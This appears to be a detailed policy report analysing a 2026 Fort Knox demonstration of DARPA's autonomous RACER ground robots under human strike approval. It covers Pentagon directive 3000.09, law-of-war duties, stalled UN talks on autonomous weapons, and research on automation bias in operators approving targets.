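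The memorandum's effect on weapons is harder to predict. It calls for faster adoption of AI and the removal of "unnecessary barriers", but also for testing and for systems that people can monitor and correct. It doesn't mention the human-judgment standard, so the Pentagon could keep, tighten or weaken it. Nguyen and Horowitz note in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that the memorandum makes the military chain of command accountable for AI rather than relying on outside regulators. Horowitz oversaw the 2023 revision at the Pentagon.

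The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new directive before the Fort Knox test, so the 2023 text is the best available guide to the rules that day. The directive could still have changed without a public announcement. A December 2023 law requires the Pentagon to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of a change, but not to announce it publicly.

### Congress and the auditors

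Senator Ruben Gallego, worried about the speed of the rewrite, asked the Pentagon in a letter how the new directive would prevent autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons from attacking American troops by mistake (Gallego, 2026). He warned that adversaries might manipulate hastily fielded systems to cause an incident, which could lead a host country to restrict American bases or flights. This risk applies directly to US European Command, whose forces operate in other countries. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes how the once obscure directive became central to a wider argument in Washington about using AI to choose what to bomb.

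Congress could set limits in law that the Pentagon couldn't change by itself. A Senate panel approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). For the rules to become law, both chambers must still pass the same text, and the president must sign it or Congress must override a veto.

Some critics questioned whether the Pentagon could apply the rules it already had. In October the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reportedly found that the Pentagon's AI oversight office was 70% understaffed, that nearly half of its plan for responsible AI was unfinished, and that its main coordinating council had gone months without meeting. These findings come from Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own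 Targets* (2026), a second-hand account on a little-known website, so they need checking against the GAO's own report.

The figures are relevant to weapons because Directive 3000.09 requires AI in weapons to follow the department's responsible AI strategy. If the figures are right, the department was slow to build its system of oversight, but they do not show that any particular weapon broke the directive.

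### The legal duties in an attack

The law of war applies regardless of the directive's rules on autonomy. The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions contains the main written rules on attacks. The United States has not ratified it, but accepts that the basic duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution bind its forces.

Distinction means that attackers may aim only at fighters and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian property. Applying it takes more than recognising uniforms and vehicle types, because a soldier who is surrendering or too badly wounded to fight is no longer a lawful target, and a civilian lorry can become one if it is carrying ammunition to the front.

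Proportionality applies after the attacker has found a lawful target. It forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Suppose a robot finds a rocket launcher next to an occupied farmhouse. Even if its software identifies the launcher correctly, someone has to estimate who is in the house, what the explosion would do to them, and how much destroying the launcher now would help. There is no agreed way to weigh these against each other. A commander might accept a risk to the house if the launcher is about to fire on a town, but not if the launcher has broken down.

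Precautions are the practical steps that make the other duties possible. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and tactics that reduce civilian harm, and give a warning if circumstances permit. They must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. For a team of robots, a feasible way to verify a target might be to send a second vehicle to look from another side. The duty to cancel continues after the operator fires. If a weapon takes two minutes to arrive, a family could walk into the area, so the operator needs a current view of the target and some way to stop the attack.

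These duties fall on the people who plan, decide on and carry out attacks. The treaty doesn't state that a person must approve each target, and governments disagree about whether someone can meet the duties by setting limits in advance. A commander might reasonably rely on such limits for an hour in a stretch of open sea, but that is much harder in a village, where a judgment about who is present can be out of date within minutes.

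Directive 3000.09 incorporates the law of war but doesn't resolve this disagreement. It requires lawyers to review each new weapon and operators to use it lawfully. Lawyers can establish that a robot can be used lawfully, but they can't approve in advance every attack it will make.

### The UN talks and the November 2026 conference

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons since agreeing on a mandate in 2013. The convention, adopted in 1980, restricts particular kinds of weapon, such as blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. In 2023 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, set a goal of a binding treaty by 2026.

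The convention's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026, a month after the Fort Knox test. Travers (2026), in *Regulating ‘Killer Robots’*, had described it as a chance for states to consider what could become the basis of an international instrument. Deen (2026), in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, reports that Guterres called for a legally binding text with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" in a video message to delegates from more than 120 countries.

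Russia blocked the agenda on the first day and later refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the compromise of Saturday 21 November, in which states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" without settling its content or whether it would be binding. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also attributes the weak result to opposition from the United States and Russia.

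The wording goes slightly further than the previous mandate, under which experts were only to formulate elements of a possible instrument. But the same countries can still block the result, so the outcome will probably be closer to Deen's "dead end" than the new mandate suggests.

The United States has long argued that the existing law of war is enough and that countries should concentrate on applying it. American officials have also said that autonomy could reduce civilian casualties by making attacks more precise. This is possible when, for example, a missile steers more accurately towards a target someone has already checked, but it is harder to establish for a robot that has to identify the target itself.

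Russia also considers existing law sufficient, and has argued that new rules would be premature while countries lack an agreed definition of these weapons. The lack of a definition is a problem, as the scattered tank formation shows, but countries often agree on definitions through negotiation. Both countries are also developing military robots, which gives them an interest in avoiding new limits.

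The International Committee of the Red Cross wants new binding rules on autonomous weapons. The rules would ban those that target people and those whose effects their users can't sufficiently predict. For all others, they would limit the types of target, the area, the length of use and the situations in which they are used, and would require human supervision. The committee is concerned that a person who activates such a weapon doesn't know exactly what it will strike, or when and where. It also objects on ethical grounds to leaving life-and-death decisions to machines.

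Many states seeking a treaty, such as Austria, favour a similar mixture of bans and limits. They fear that it will be unclear who is responsible for an unlawful attack, and that cheap autonomous weapons will spread to more armies and armed groups. Campaigners add that the technology is already in use while diplomatic talks continue. Nicole van Rooijen of Stop Killer Robots, a coalition campaigning for a treaty, said after the conference that delay "puts civilians and humanity at risk".

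These states could negotiate elsewhere without the consensus rule, as supporters of a ban on anti-personnel mines did in the 1990s. They would probably get stronger rules, but the United States and Russia could refuse to join, as both did with the mine ban. Even a strong treaty would probably not prohibit robots like those at Fort Knox as long as an operator selects every target, because the proposals concern weapons that select targets themselves. Such a treaty could apply to the same robots if an army removed the approval step.

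## The Fort Knox demonstration of 15 October 2026, step by step

On Fort Knox's St. Vith Range, a person sent four robots to look for a threat. Software drove the vehicles, detected a possible target and stopped the leading vehicle to wait for orders. The person then decided on the attack.

The fullest account of the sequence is *美國防部測試人機協作戰車 AI偵測目標人類握攻擊權* (2026), which the Taiwanese news outlet 商傳媒 compiled in Chinese from foreign press reports. It agrees with Campbell and Slayton on the main events and adds how the run began. Their agreement is weak confirmation, because both articles rely on Jason Gregory, who helped run the experiment for DARPA.

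| Step | What happened | Who or what acted | What is unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The operator received a satellite image of a mock threat and sent the robots to look | Person | Who or what found the threat in the image |
| 2 | One vehicle climbed a hill while three waited | Software drove | Who chose that vehicle and the order of movement |
| 3 | Halfway up, it detected a possible target and stopped | Software | What the target was, and which sensor picked it up |
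| 4 | Two more vehicles moved up in support | Software drove | Whether a person ordered them forward |
| 5 | The operator decided to attack | Person | What the operator saw, and how long the decision took |
| 6 | A simulated rocket strike hit a target about 300 yards away | Person gave the command | Where the rocket came from, and whether anything flew |

### The satellite image

An analyst or recognition software may have found the threat in the satellite image before the operator could act on it. Or the organisers, who knew where they had put their mock target, may have supplied a picture of the right place. Campbell and Slayton's description, that the system used satellite images "to help locate potential targets", fits all three possibilities.

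How hard the robots' search was depends on how far the image narrowed the area they had to cover. Suppose it cut the area from four square kilometres to a circle with a radius of 100 metres, which is about 127 times smaller. If harmless lookalikes are spread evenly across the ground, the number that could cause a false alarm falls by the same factor. A robot given such a precise location is mostly checking a known place, so its success is weak evidence that it could find an enemy without that help.

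Tips also go out of date. A vehicle moving at 15 km/h covers 2.5 kilometres in ten minutes, so if the image is ten minutes old, the area to search is a circle of nearly 20 square kilometres. A stationary mock target doesn't create this problem, but it isn't clear whether the one at Fort Knox moved.

Even a recent satellite image usually needs checking from the ground. The sharpest commercial satellites record about 30 centimetres of ground per pixel, so a tank seven metres long and three and a half metres wide fills roughly 23 by 12 pixels. That is enough to notice a vehicle in the open, but a net or tree canopy can hide it, and a decent dummy may look the same from above. A robot on the ground gets a closer view from the side.

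Campbell and Slayton describe the first vehicle as "guided by satellite imagery", which could mean that the imagery only supplied a destination or that it also helped the software choose a way up the hill. Help with the route would be useful, because RACER's autonomy stack maps only the ground near the vehicle and a satellite image could show where a wood ends. But if the vehicle had that help, the run didn't test DARPA's claim that the vehicles can manage without a route mapped in advance.

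### One vehicle climbs the hill

The first vehicle scanned the surrounding ground as it climbed, and the other three stayed behind. Armies often move this way so that an ambush catches one vehicle instead of four. The software could control the vehicles because they are drive-by-wire, meaning electrical signals work the steering, throttle and brakes.

It is less clear who arranged the movement. The software may have picked the leading vehicle, as the swarm software in DARPA's OFFSET programme picked drones for a task. The operator may also have picked it, or the organisers may have fixed the order beforehand. In a blog post quoted by Tom's Hardware, DARPA said the vehicles "worked as a team". If the organisers fixed the order, the teamwork was mainly their work. They could have tested the software's part by disabling the leading vehicle without warning and seeing whether another took its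 place.

### Detecting the target and stopping

Halfway up the hill, the vehicle "abruptly stopped", in Campbell and Slayton's words, because it had detected a possible target. A vehicle there usually can't see over the top, so the target was probably on the near side or on another slope.

Both articles call it a "potential" target, which suggests that the software detected something and the operator had to judge what it was. The difficulty of the detection depends largely on the target. A truck with a warm engine stands out in an infrared image, while a cold steel hulk or a painted board may not.

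If the 300 yards (about 274 metres) was the distance from the vehicle that made the detection, ordinary equipment could plausibly have detected the target, at least if nothing hid it. At that distance, a seven-metre vehicle seen from the side would span about 1.5 degrees, or about 32 pixels on a camera that spreads 2,000 pixels over 90 degrees. A three-metre-wide vehicle seen head-on would span only about 14 pixels. A lens covering 30 degrees would triple both pixel counts, but the camera would have to sweep back and forth to search the same area.

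Three hundred yards is also a dangerous distance for a scout. Tanks and anti-tank missiles can hit a vehicle from several times farther away, so an alert enemy in open country would probably have fired first. In woods or among hedges, though, neither side can usually see much farther than that.

Stopping was a sensible rule for a demonstration because it gave the operator a steady picture and time to think. In real use, the scout would also stop for every false alarm. At one picture a second and one false alarm per thousand pictures, it would stop needlessly about every 17 minutes. If the operator needed two minutes to dismiss each alarm, the scout would sit still for about seven minutes an hour where an enemy might see it. Backing out of sight before reporting would be safer, but the operator would lose the live view of the target.

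### Two vehicles move up, and one does not appear again

Two of the waiting vehicles then advanced. Campbell and Slayton say the vehicles went "to provide support", and 商傳媒 uses a Chinese term for covering support, which means protecting whoever is in front. That would require a weapon or a jammer ready to use. The vehicles could also have supported the first one by looking at the target from other angles, which would have let the operator check the first report.

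The robots moved before the strike, and it isn't clear whether the operator sent them. If the software sent them, they were taking up positions around something before a person had decided whether it was a target. That would be consistent with DARPA's statements on human control, which cover attacks but not movement. But an enemy or a frightened civilian might react to three robots closing in, whatever the operator decided afterwards.

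The description of the run accounts for three of the four vehicles. The fourth waited at the start, and its later role is unknown. It may have been a reserve, carried a payload the scenario didn't need, relayed radio messages from behind, or broken down. According to the photo caption, one operator supervised four vehicles. That could be true in any of these cases, but a parked vehicle needs little supervision, and the attack itself may have involved only three active robots.

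### The decision and the strike

The operator received information about the detected target and could decide how to respond, including whether to attack. According to the Tom's Hardware headline, the ground vehicles "detected, tracked, and engaged" simulated threats. This wording suggests that they handled the whole attack, but the line below the headline corrects that impression.

In this run the operator approved the attack, which shows that the approval step could pass an attack on to a weapon. A harder test would have included a harmless object that the software reported as a target and the operator had to reject.

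The weapon is the least clear part of the demonstration. Campbell and Slayton write that an operator could launch an explosive drone at what the vehicles found, but the strike they describe used a simulated rocket. The system probably had both options, and the organisers used the rocket in this run. The rocket could have come from one of the robots or from a launcher elsewhere on the range.

The caption to one of Eric Pilgrim's photographs probably uses "live fire" loosely, since soldiers apply the term to a whole category of range training. "Simulated" is also ambiguous. The organisers may have fired a practice rocket without a warhead, set off a small charge near the target, or had a computer register a hit. 商傳媒 says a simulated rocket was launched and struck precisely, which sounds like a practice round. If no rocket flew, the hit is not evidence of accuracy, or of whether the robots had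 calculated the target's position correctly.

### What the vehicles carried

It isn't clear which vehicle carried which of the sensing, kinetic and non-kinetic payloads. The explosive drone and the simulated rocket were kinetic. The non-kinetic payload may have been a jammer, but it had no part in the attack as described.

The leading vehicle carried a drone that could either inspect a target or carry a munition, according to 商傳媒. The drone could have given the operator a quick second look at a target. At 15 metres per second, a drone covers 300 yards in about 18 seconds, and from overhead it might show that a suspected gun carrier behind a hedge is a tractor. It isn't clear whether the drone took off on 15 October.

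The choice between a drone and a rocket also affects how long the operator has to call off the strike. An explosive drone with a camera and a working radio link can show the target until shortly before impact, so the operator could turn it away if a person walked into view. An unguided rocket would cover 300 yards in a second or two, and nobody could divert it after launch. The drone is slower and depends on a radio signal that an enemy can jam, but the extra time to call off the strike is usually worth having when the target isn't about to shoot.

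### The "space-to-tactical" link

In its video, DARPA calls the event the "first-ever space-to-tactical ground autonomy experiment of its kind". "Space" refers to the satellites, and "tactical" to the level at which small military units fight. Satellite pictures have traditionally gone first to intelligence analysts and then through a headquarters to such units, which takes time. At Fort Knox, the person directing the robots worked from a satellite image, and the robots then checked it on the ground.

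The "first-ever" claim depends heavily on the words "ground" and "of its kind", because the Army had already combined satellites with drones. UAS Magazine's *Scientific Systems demonstrates Space and Air Assets for U.S. Army RCCTO ARTIST*, a company announcement, describes demonstrations for the Army's office for rapidly fielding new technology. The satellites used radar, which can produce images at night and through cloud. Target recognition software processed data from both the satellites and the drones, and part of the software came from Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for finding objects in imagery with AI. The Fort Knox test replaced the drones with vehicles that had to cross rough ground, a real addition but a smaller one than the video's title suggests.

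The Fort Knox link may have been simpler in one respect, because the satellite image went to a person who then gave the robots their task, so software didn't have to turn the image into an order. That arrangement lets a person catch a mistake early but adds some delay. The length of the delay isn't known. In a video, an image taken on an earlier day and loaded before the run would look the same as one that had arrived a minute before.

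### Why EUCOM asked, and why Kentucky

US European Command wanted to see whether the robots could give commanders early warning and help them make decisions, as well as keep soldiers out of danger. It had some experience with the technology from July 2025, when a driverless vehicle took part in Agile Spirit, an exercise it directed. Joint Base San Antonio's article about the exercise describes Overland AI's ULTRA. Jonathan Fauth, the exercise's lead planner, said US Army exercises in Europe and Africa were meant to improve understanding of how technology could be used.

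商傳媒 also names EUCOM as the source of the request. The "European allies" in Tom's Hardware's report may be a misreading of "European Command".

DARPA's post describes the Fort Knox terrain, which stood in for Europe's, as a "rolling landscape". It was a useful change for RACER's software from the Californian desert where the programme began. A first visit to Kentucky would also have been a good opportunity to show the one-day retraining that DARPA claims, but it isn't clear whether the team retrained the software for Fort Knox or how often it had practised on the range.

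A Kentucky hillside in October can reproduce slopes, trees and short views. But an army range has no enemy, and it has few of the villages, parked cars and farm machinery that make it hard to tell targets from civilian property in much of Europe.

### What Gregory said

Gregory described the purpose as a search for "potential operational value and relevant technical challenges". Gregory also said that the team had spent about five years on software for fast off-road driving, aiming to get close to a human driver's speed. This fits RACER's start in 2021 and suggests that the team's main experience was in off-road driving. Gregory also began the explanation of the vehicles with driving, saying that soldiers assign a task and the software carries it out without anyone having to steer.

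Gregory said that the robots did all the moving and detecting but would not fire before a human gave the order. (商傳媒 gives the statement in Chinese, so the original English wording may differ.) A person had chosen where to send the robots, so "all the moving and detecting" slightly overstates their role if it refers to the whole operation.

The ban on firing could work in two ways. The weapon's electronics might be unable to fire without a signal from the operator's controls, so a fault in the recognition software couldn't cause a launch. Or the software might be able to send the firing command but be programmed to wait for approval, in which case a coding error or a changed setting could let it fire without approval. Gregory's statement is consistent with both. Engineers would want to know which one DARPA used before putting live rockets on the vehicles.

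DARPA also mentioned other possible uses, including carrying food and ammunition and helping to evacuate the wounded. These are similar to the jobs the Army was already selecting companies to do, and they don't require deciding whether to fire.

### RACER vehicles after the end of RACER

DARPA had announced in January that RACER "approaches its conclusion" and that the programme's effects would last beyond its official end date. This is consistent with the use of its vehicles in October. The end of a research programme stops its planned work and funding, but the vehicles and software remain, and a military command can ask to try them. Campbell and Slayton say only that the four vehicles came out of RACER, so it isn't clear whether RACER, EUCOM or another source paid for the experiment. Gregory's role doesn't show who paid either, since the article calls Gregory DARPA's deputy programme manager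 and the caption calls Gregory a technical advisor.

### Where the system fits in Directive 3000.09

As Gregory described it, the system was semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's directive, and so exempt from senior review, because the operator selected the target by approving an attack on it. The satellite image doesn't change this classification, because it only indicated where to look, not whether to attack.

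The drone is the payload most likely to change who selects the target. An operator who launches the drone at a vehicle on the screen has selected the target. But if that vehicle drives behind a barn and the drone picks a similar-looking vehicle instead, the drone has made the selection. An operator who sent the drone to search an area and hit whatever target it found would be using an autonomous weapon, which needs senior review before fielding.

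The classification had little practical effect on the 15 October demonstration. The strike was simulated and nobody was fielding a weapon, so the fielding review wasn't due. The classification would matter if the Army or EUCOM wanted to take the same system to Europe with live munitions.

### The missing measurements

DARPA does not appear to have published the figures that would show how well the system worked:

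- how many runs the team made, and how many of them failed
- what share of the mock targets the vehicles found, and how many false alarms they raised
- how often a person had to take over the driving
- whether anyone jammed the radio links or satellite positioning
- whether the range held decoys, or people and vehicles standing in for civilians
- how long the operator took to decide

The number of runs is the most basic of these. If a system has probability p of succeeding on each run, its chance of completing n similar, independent runs without a failure is pⁿ. Setting pⁿ to 0.05 and solving for p gives the lowest success rate that a perfect record supports at the usual 95% confidence level.

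| Successful runs, no failures | Lowest success rate the record supports |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |

A system that usually fails could therefore still produce one good run. If the published run was the best of several, it is even weaker evidence of reliability. A single run can show that the parts work together, which is a reasonable aim for DARPA's proof of concept, but it can't show that they do so reliably.

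Measuring the false alarm rate takes hours of searching ground with no targets. A vehicle that searched such ground for an hour without a false alarm could still, at the same confidence level, have a true rate as high as three an hour. Ten hours without a false alarm would lower that limit to 0.3 an hour.

The number of driving interventions would show whether one operator can manage four vehicles. Suppose each vehicle needs three minutes of remote driving every half hour. If no two need help at once, four vehicles take up 24 minutes of the operator's time every hour. A target report arriving at a random moment would then have a 40% chance of coming in while the operator is busy driving. Jamming might also prevent the report from arriving at all.

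Decision time matters most when the target is moving. A truck travelling at 30 km/h covers 500 metres in a minute, so an operator who takes a minute to decide may approve an attack on a place the truck has already left. Deciding in five seconds avoids that problem but leaves hardly any time to look for a family nearby.

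## What an operator's approval can and cannot prevent

DARPA says the robots at Fort Knox move and detect targets, while a person decides on any attack. That person can stop many wrongful attacks but can't act on a target the software never reports. When real targets are rare, even a careful operator may approve nearly as many false targets as real ones.

### What the operator needs

An operator usually judges a target from a picture. The recognition software on the vehicle can use the full image, but the radio link may have room only for a compressed copy, so the operator may see less detail than the software did. An operator who can't make out the object has little basis for overruling the software's label of "tank". The vehicle could send a small, sharp crop instead, but that would cut out the surroundings, which might include a farmyard or a line of refugees.

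Even a sharp picture doesn't show whether an allied unit moved into the area ten minutes ago or whether the vehicle's crew has offered by radio to surrender. The operator also needs an up-to-date map of friendly forces and someone to ask.

The link has to carry video to the operator and the operator's decision back to the robot. An operator will notice if jamming cuts the link completely. A delay is harder to spot, because an old picture of a parked truck looks the same as a live one. If the video arrives three seconds late, a car travelling at 50 km/h is already about 40 metres from where the operator sees it. An order to call off the attack would arrive with the same delay.

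The operator must also be free to refuse. A corporal who rejects a report of a real gun may have to answer to the soldiers it fires on, while a wrong approval is easier to excuse if the software recommended it. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite contrary evidence that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action. But they also warn about standing procedures that tell staff to trust software more than its accuracy warrants. The senior officers who wrote such a procedure would be more to blame than the operator for errors made under it.

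### Why half the approvals can be wrong

The numbers in this example are invented. Four robots search an area with 1,000 possible targets, five of which are real. The software finds 90% of the real targets and wrongly flags 2% of the other objects. On average, it reports 4.5 real targets (90% of 5) and 19.9 false ones (2% of 995).

The operator approves 95% of the real targets and rejects 80% of the false ones. That leads to attacks on about 4.3 real targets and 4.0 false ones, so 48% of the approvals are wrong. The operator still prevents about 16 wrongful attacks. Software firing by itself would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 2% to 0.4% to attack as few false targets.

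The result depends heavily on how many false alarms the operator rejects.

| False alarms rejected | Real targets approved | False targets approved | Share of approvals that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.3 | 19.9 | 82% |
| 50% | 4.3 | 10.0 | 70% |
| 80% | 4.3 | 4.0 | 48% |
| 90% | 4.3 | 2.0 | 32% |
| 95% | 4.3 | 1.0 | 19% |
| 99% | 4.3 | 0.2 | 4% |

To get the share of wrong approvals below 10%, the operator would have to reject nearly 98% of the false alarms. That would be difficult, because the software has already discarded the objects that look least like targets. The figures in the table also hold only if a stricter operator approves just as many real targets, which is unlikely. If an operator who rejected 95% of the false alarms approved only 70% of the real targets, 24% of the approvals would be wrong instead of 19%, and almost two of the five targets would escape.

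False approvals are so common here because real targets are rare. If 50 of the 1,000 objects were targets, the same software and operator would produce 42.8 correct approvals and 3.8 wrong ones, so 8% of approvals would be wrong. A test range with many mock targets and little else can therefore make an approval step look far more reliable than it would be in the countryside.

### How long a decision takes

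The software in the example sends the operator about 24 reports. The operator can study each one if they arrive over an afternoon, but many may arrive at once if four vehicles reach open ground together.

An experiment in Montreal gives an idea of how quickly people fall behind. Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan (2025), in *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams*, asked volunteers to sort moving dots on a simulated radar screen into hostile and non-hostile. The volunteers clicked a dot to see its speed, altitude, origin and other details, then followed a decision tree to classify it. Anyone who followed the tree perfectly would recognise 87% of the hostile objects and wrongly call 4.6% of the others hostile.

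Volunteers took about 12 seconds to classify each object, so they could finish ten in a two-minute round. The computer classified any remaining objects at random. A simple model of this process roughly matched the measured results. With 15 objects, a volunteer classifies ten and the computer classifies the other five at random, so the share of hostile objects recognised falls to about 75% and the share of harmless objects called hostile rises to about 20%.

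The researchers chose to use random guesses, whereas a weapon that needs approval would leave unfinished reports waiting. But the study probably understates how badly people cope with overload, because the researchers discarded the results of the 10 volunteers, out of 28, who completed less than 55% of their tasks. At 12 seconds each, the 24 reports in the invented example would take almost five minutes to review, and judging a half-hidden vehicle is probably harder than following a decision tree.

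### Do people defer to the machine?

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its accuracy justifies. People can also make the opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, and ignore a machine that is right.

The two main experiments on military identification share an author, Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision of Directive 3000.09. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from an aircraft's shape whether it belonged to their own country or an adversary. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

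People changed their answers in 23% of the trials with advice. How readily they followed the AI depended on how much they knew about the technology. After adjustment for other differences, the estimated rate of switching was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those who knew a little more, and 16% for those who knew the most. A little familiarity seems to make people overconfident in the AI, though these rates also include switches from a wrong answer to a right one.

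The participants were also poor at the task. In the practice rounds, with clear pictures and no time limit, they averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five, barely better than chance. Someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice, so the results may apply less to trained operators.

Kahn and colleagues therefore gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age from the earlier survey who had been to university. Across all trials, including those where the AI's advice was right, the cadets followed wrong advice 3.9% of the time and the civilians 9.0%. When the advice was wrong, cadets had about an 8% chance of following it and civilians about 18%, according to the researchers' statistical model.

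The cadets averaged 77% in practice and the civilians 52%, but the model controlled for these scores, so skill alone probably doesn't explain the difference. It might come from training or from the kind of person who goes to West Point.

The same study probably overstates algorithm aversion when it reports that both groups refused correct advice in about 45% of trials. It counts 516 trials for the cadets, which is close to the total number of easy tasks with AI advice (236 cadets with five easy tasks each, 44% of them with advice, gives about 519). The count therefore seems to include trials where the cadet's first answer already agreed with the AI and there was nothing to change.

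In both experiments, people committed to an answer before they saw the advice. At Fort Knox, the software reported a possible target first, so the operator had no earlier answer to defend. A non-military study, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), suggests that this order could matter. It used 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence, and the AI got 76 of them wrong. When people were shown the AI's output directly, they adopted its wrong answers more often than not. The questions were different from those in the two experiments and probably harder, so the order may not explain the higher rate. Still, 8% looks like an optimistic estimate for an operator who sees a box labelled "tank" before anything else.

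None of these experiments measured how often people miss a target because the software didn't report it. An operator who gets used to waiting for reports may stop watching the video.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two coalition aircraft, a British Tornado in March and a US Navy F/A-18 in April, killing three airmen. Patriot tracks objects by radar and is designed to distinguish friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft and missiles, partly by sending a radio signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically.

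Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to failures in the tracking and identification systems. Those failures started a series of human and machine errors, and the units' established practice of defaulting to the automated settings made matters worse.

A Patriot crew sees aircraft only as symbols on a screen. If the computer has labelled a symbol wrongly, the crew can't discover the mistake by looking at it again. They need other information, such as the routes of allied flights, and enough time to use it. An operator like the one at Fort Knox has the advantage of seeing a picture of the target, but loses much of that advantage if the picture is blurred and the software's label is the clearest thing on the screen.

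The accidents show that putting trained people in charge of a weapon isn't enough to prevent such mistakes if they rely on the same faulty information as the computer. It's impossible to tell from the accidents how often operators do prevent them, since a crew's decision not to shoot attracts little attention.

### Is approval worth keeping?

Supporters of human approval argue that it catches errors and keeps someone responsible for each attack. Gen. James Rainey took this view when he said that soldiers should never leave the ethical decisions of combat to a robot. The invented example supports the claim about errors, since the operator stopped four out of five wrongful attacks. The claim about responsibility is harder to support, because an operator with ten seconds and a blurred picture can be held responsible on paper for a decision that the software and the commander's instructions had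 largely determined.

Jessica Dorsey, Marta Bo and other scholars have raised a similar objection to AI in targeting. They warn that operators may passively accept the software's output, making approval a formality. According to Kahn and colleagues, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used a targeting program called the Maven Smart System to match the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell with 20 people instead of more than 2,000. Some of that reduction in staff comes from faster searching and paperwork, but 20 people can't give each target as much attention as 2,000 could.

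Kahn and colleagues reply that this is mainly a problem of people and procedures, which armies can correct, and their cadets did follow bad advice less often than civilians did. They also dispute early reports that Israeli operators had only seconds to judge each recommendation from Lavender, a program that listed suspected fighters in Gaza. They think the results reflected the level of confidence that Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. If so, the commanders had made much of the decision before any operator saw a name. The same is true of ground robots, because whoever sets the detector's threshold also decides how many false alarms the operator will face.

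Others doubt that people are the safer judges. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that robots could behave better than soldiers in some situations, because a robot doesn't need to protect itself and can wait until it is sure. Kahn and colleagues' clearest example of human error is the shooting down of an Iranian airliner in 1988 by the USS Vincennes, an American warship. They write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this and relied on their own wrong judgment.

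The Vincennes case is good evidence that frightened people can overrule a correct machine. But the Patriot's identification system failed, so the two cases together don't favour either human or machine judgement. Arkin's argument applies less to remote operators, who are not under fire and can risk losing a robot. They can also wait for a better view if their commander lets them.

Speed and jamming create the strongest pressure to drop approval. If an enemy cuts the radio link, a robot that must wait for permission can't attack, but an opponent's robot without that rule can. In *Beyond Belief*, an essay for the US Army War College, Hill and Gerras (2024) argue that ethical concerns should not limit the development of military AI that makes lethal decisions by itself. They write that such objections have rarely stopped a new weapon, and that governments regulate weapons better once both sides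 have them.

Their history is too pessimistic, since governments banned blinding lasers in the 1990s before armies had used them widely. But they are right that disliking a weapon doesn't make it impossible or keep rivals from building it. Large numbers of robots add to the pressure by leaving less time for each decision. Replicator, a Pentagon programme to field thousands of cheap drones, might speed up decisions on lethal autonomy (Bajak, 2023, *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*).

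Speed matters less for a scouting robot than for a ship under missile attack. If the robot loses its link to the operator, it can stop, back away or try again from another hill, and the usual consequence is a missed target or a lost robot. The case for letting it fire without an operator's approval is therefore much weaker, although a commander whose robots keep stopping under jamming will be tempted to argue for it anyway.

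### Making approval work better

Showing the operator how uncertain the software is seems likely to help, and the cadets did respond to a simple version of this. They changed their answers 8.5% of the time when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, and 4.6% when they described it as still being tested. For the civilians, the rates were almost equal, at 11.7% and 11.4%. The advice was right or wrong at random under both descriptions, so the experiment shows that the cadets paid attention to the warning, but not that it made them more accurate.

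How the software presents its uncertainty can also affect the operator's judgment. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, people who saw the AI's two leading answers instead of one scored 17 percentage points higher than unaided people on questions the AI had got right. On questions it had got wrong, they scored about 5 points higher, a difference small enough to be chance. A robot might similarly report "gun carrier or tractor" instead of "gun carrier, 62%". Longer explanations are riskier. A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

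Training probably helps, but a short course could do harm if people with a little knowledge of AI are the most inclined to follow its recommendations. The soldier at Fort Hood who learned a RACER vehicle's basic controls in about an hour would need much longer to learn how target recognition fails. People also made more automation-bias errors with a system that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied, according to a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera. Trainers could counter this by adding false targets to exercises, as airport scanners insert pictures of fake weapons to keep baggage screeners alert.

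A second operator would make a large difference if the two operators judged independently. Suppose both must approve an attack, and each approves 95% of real targets and 20% of false ones. The 19.9 false reports in the example then lead to 0.8 wrongful attacks instead of 4.0, while 4.1 real targets are still approved. The share of attacks that are wrongful falls from 48% to 16%. Much of the benefit disappears if both operators rely on the same blurred picture, or if the second can see that the first has already approved.

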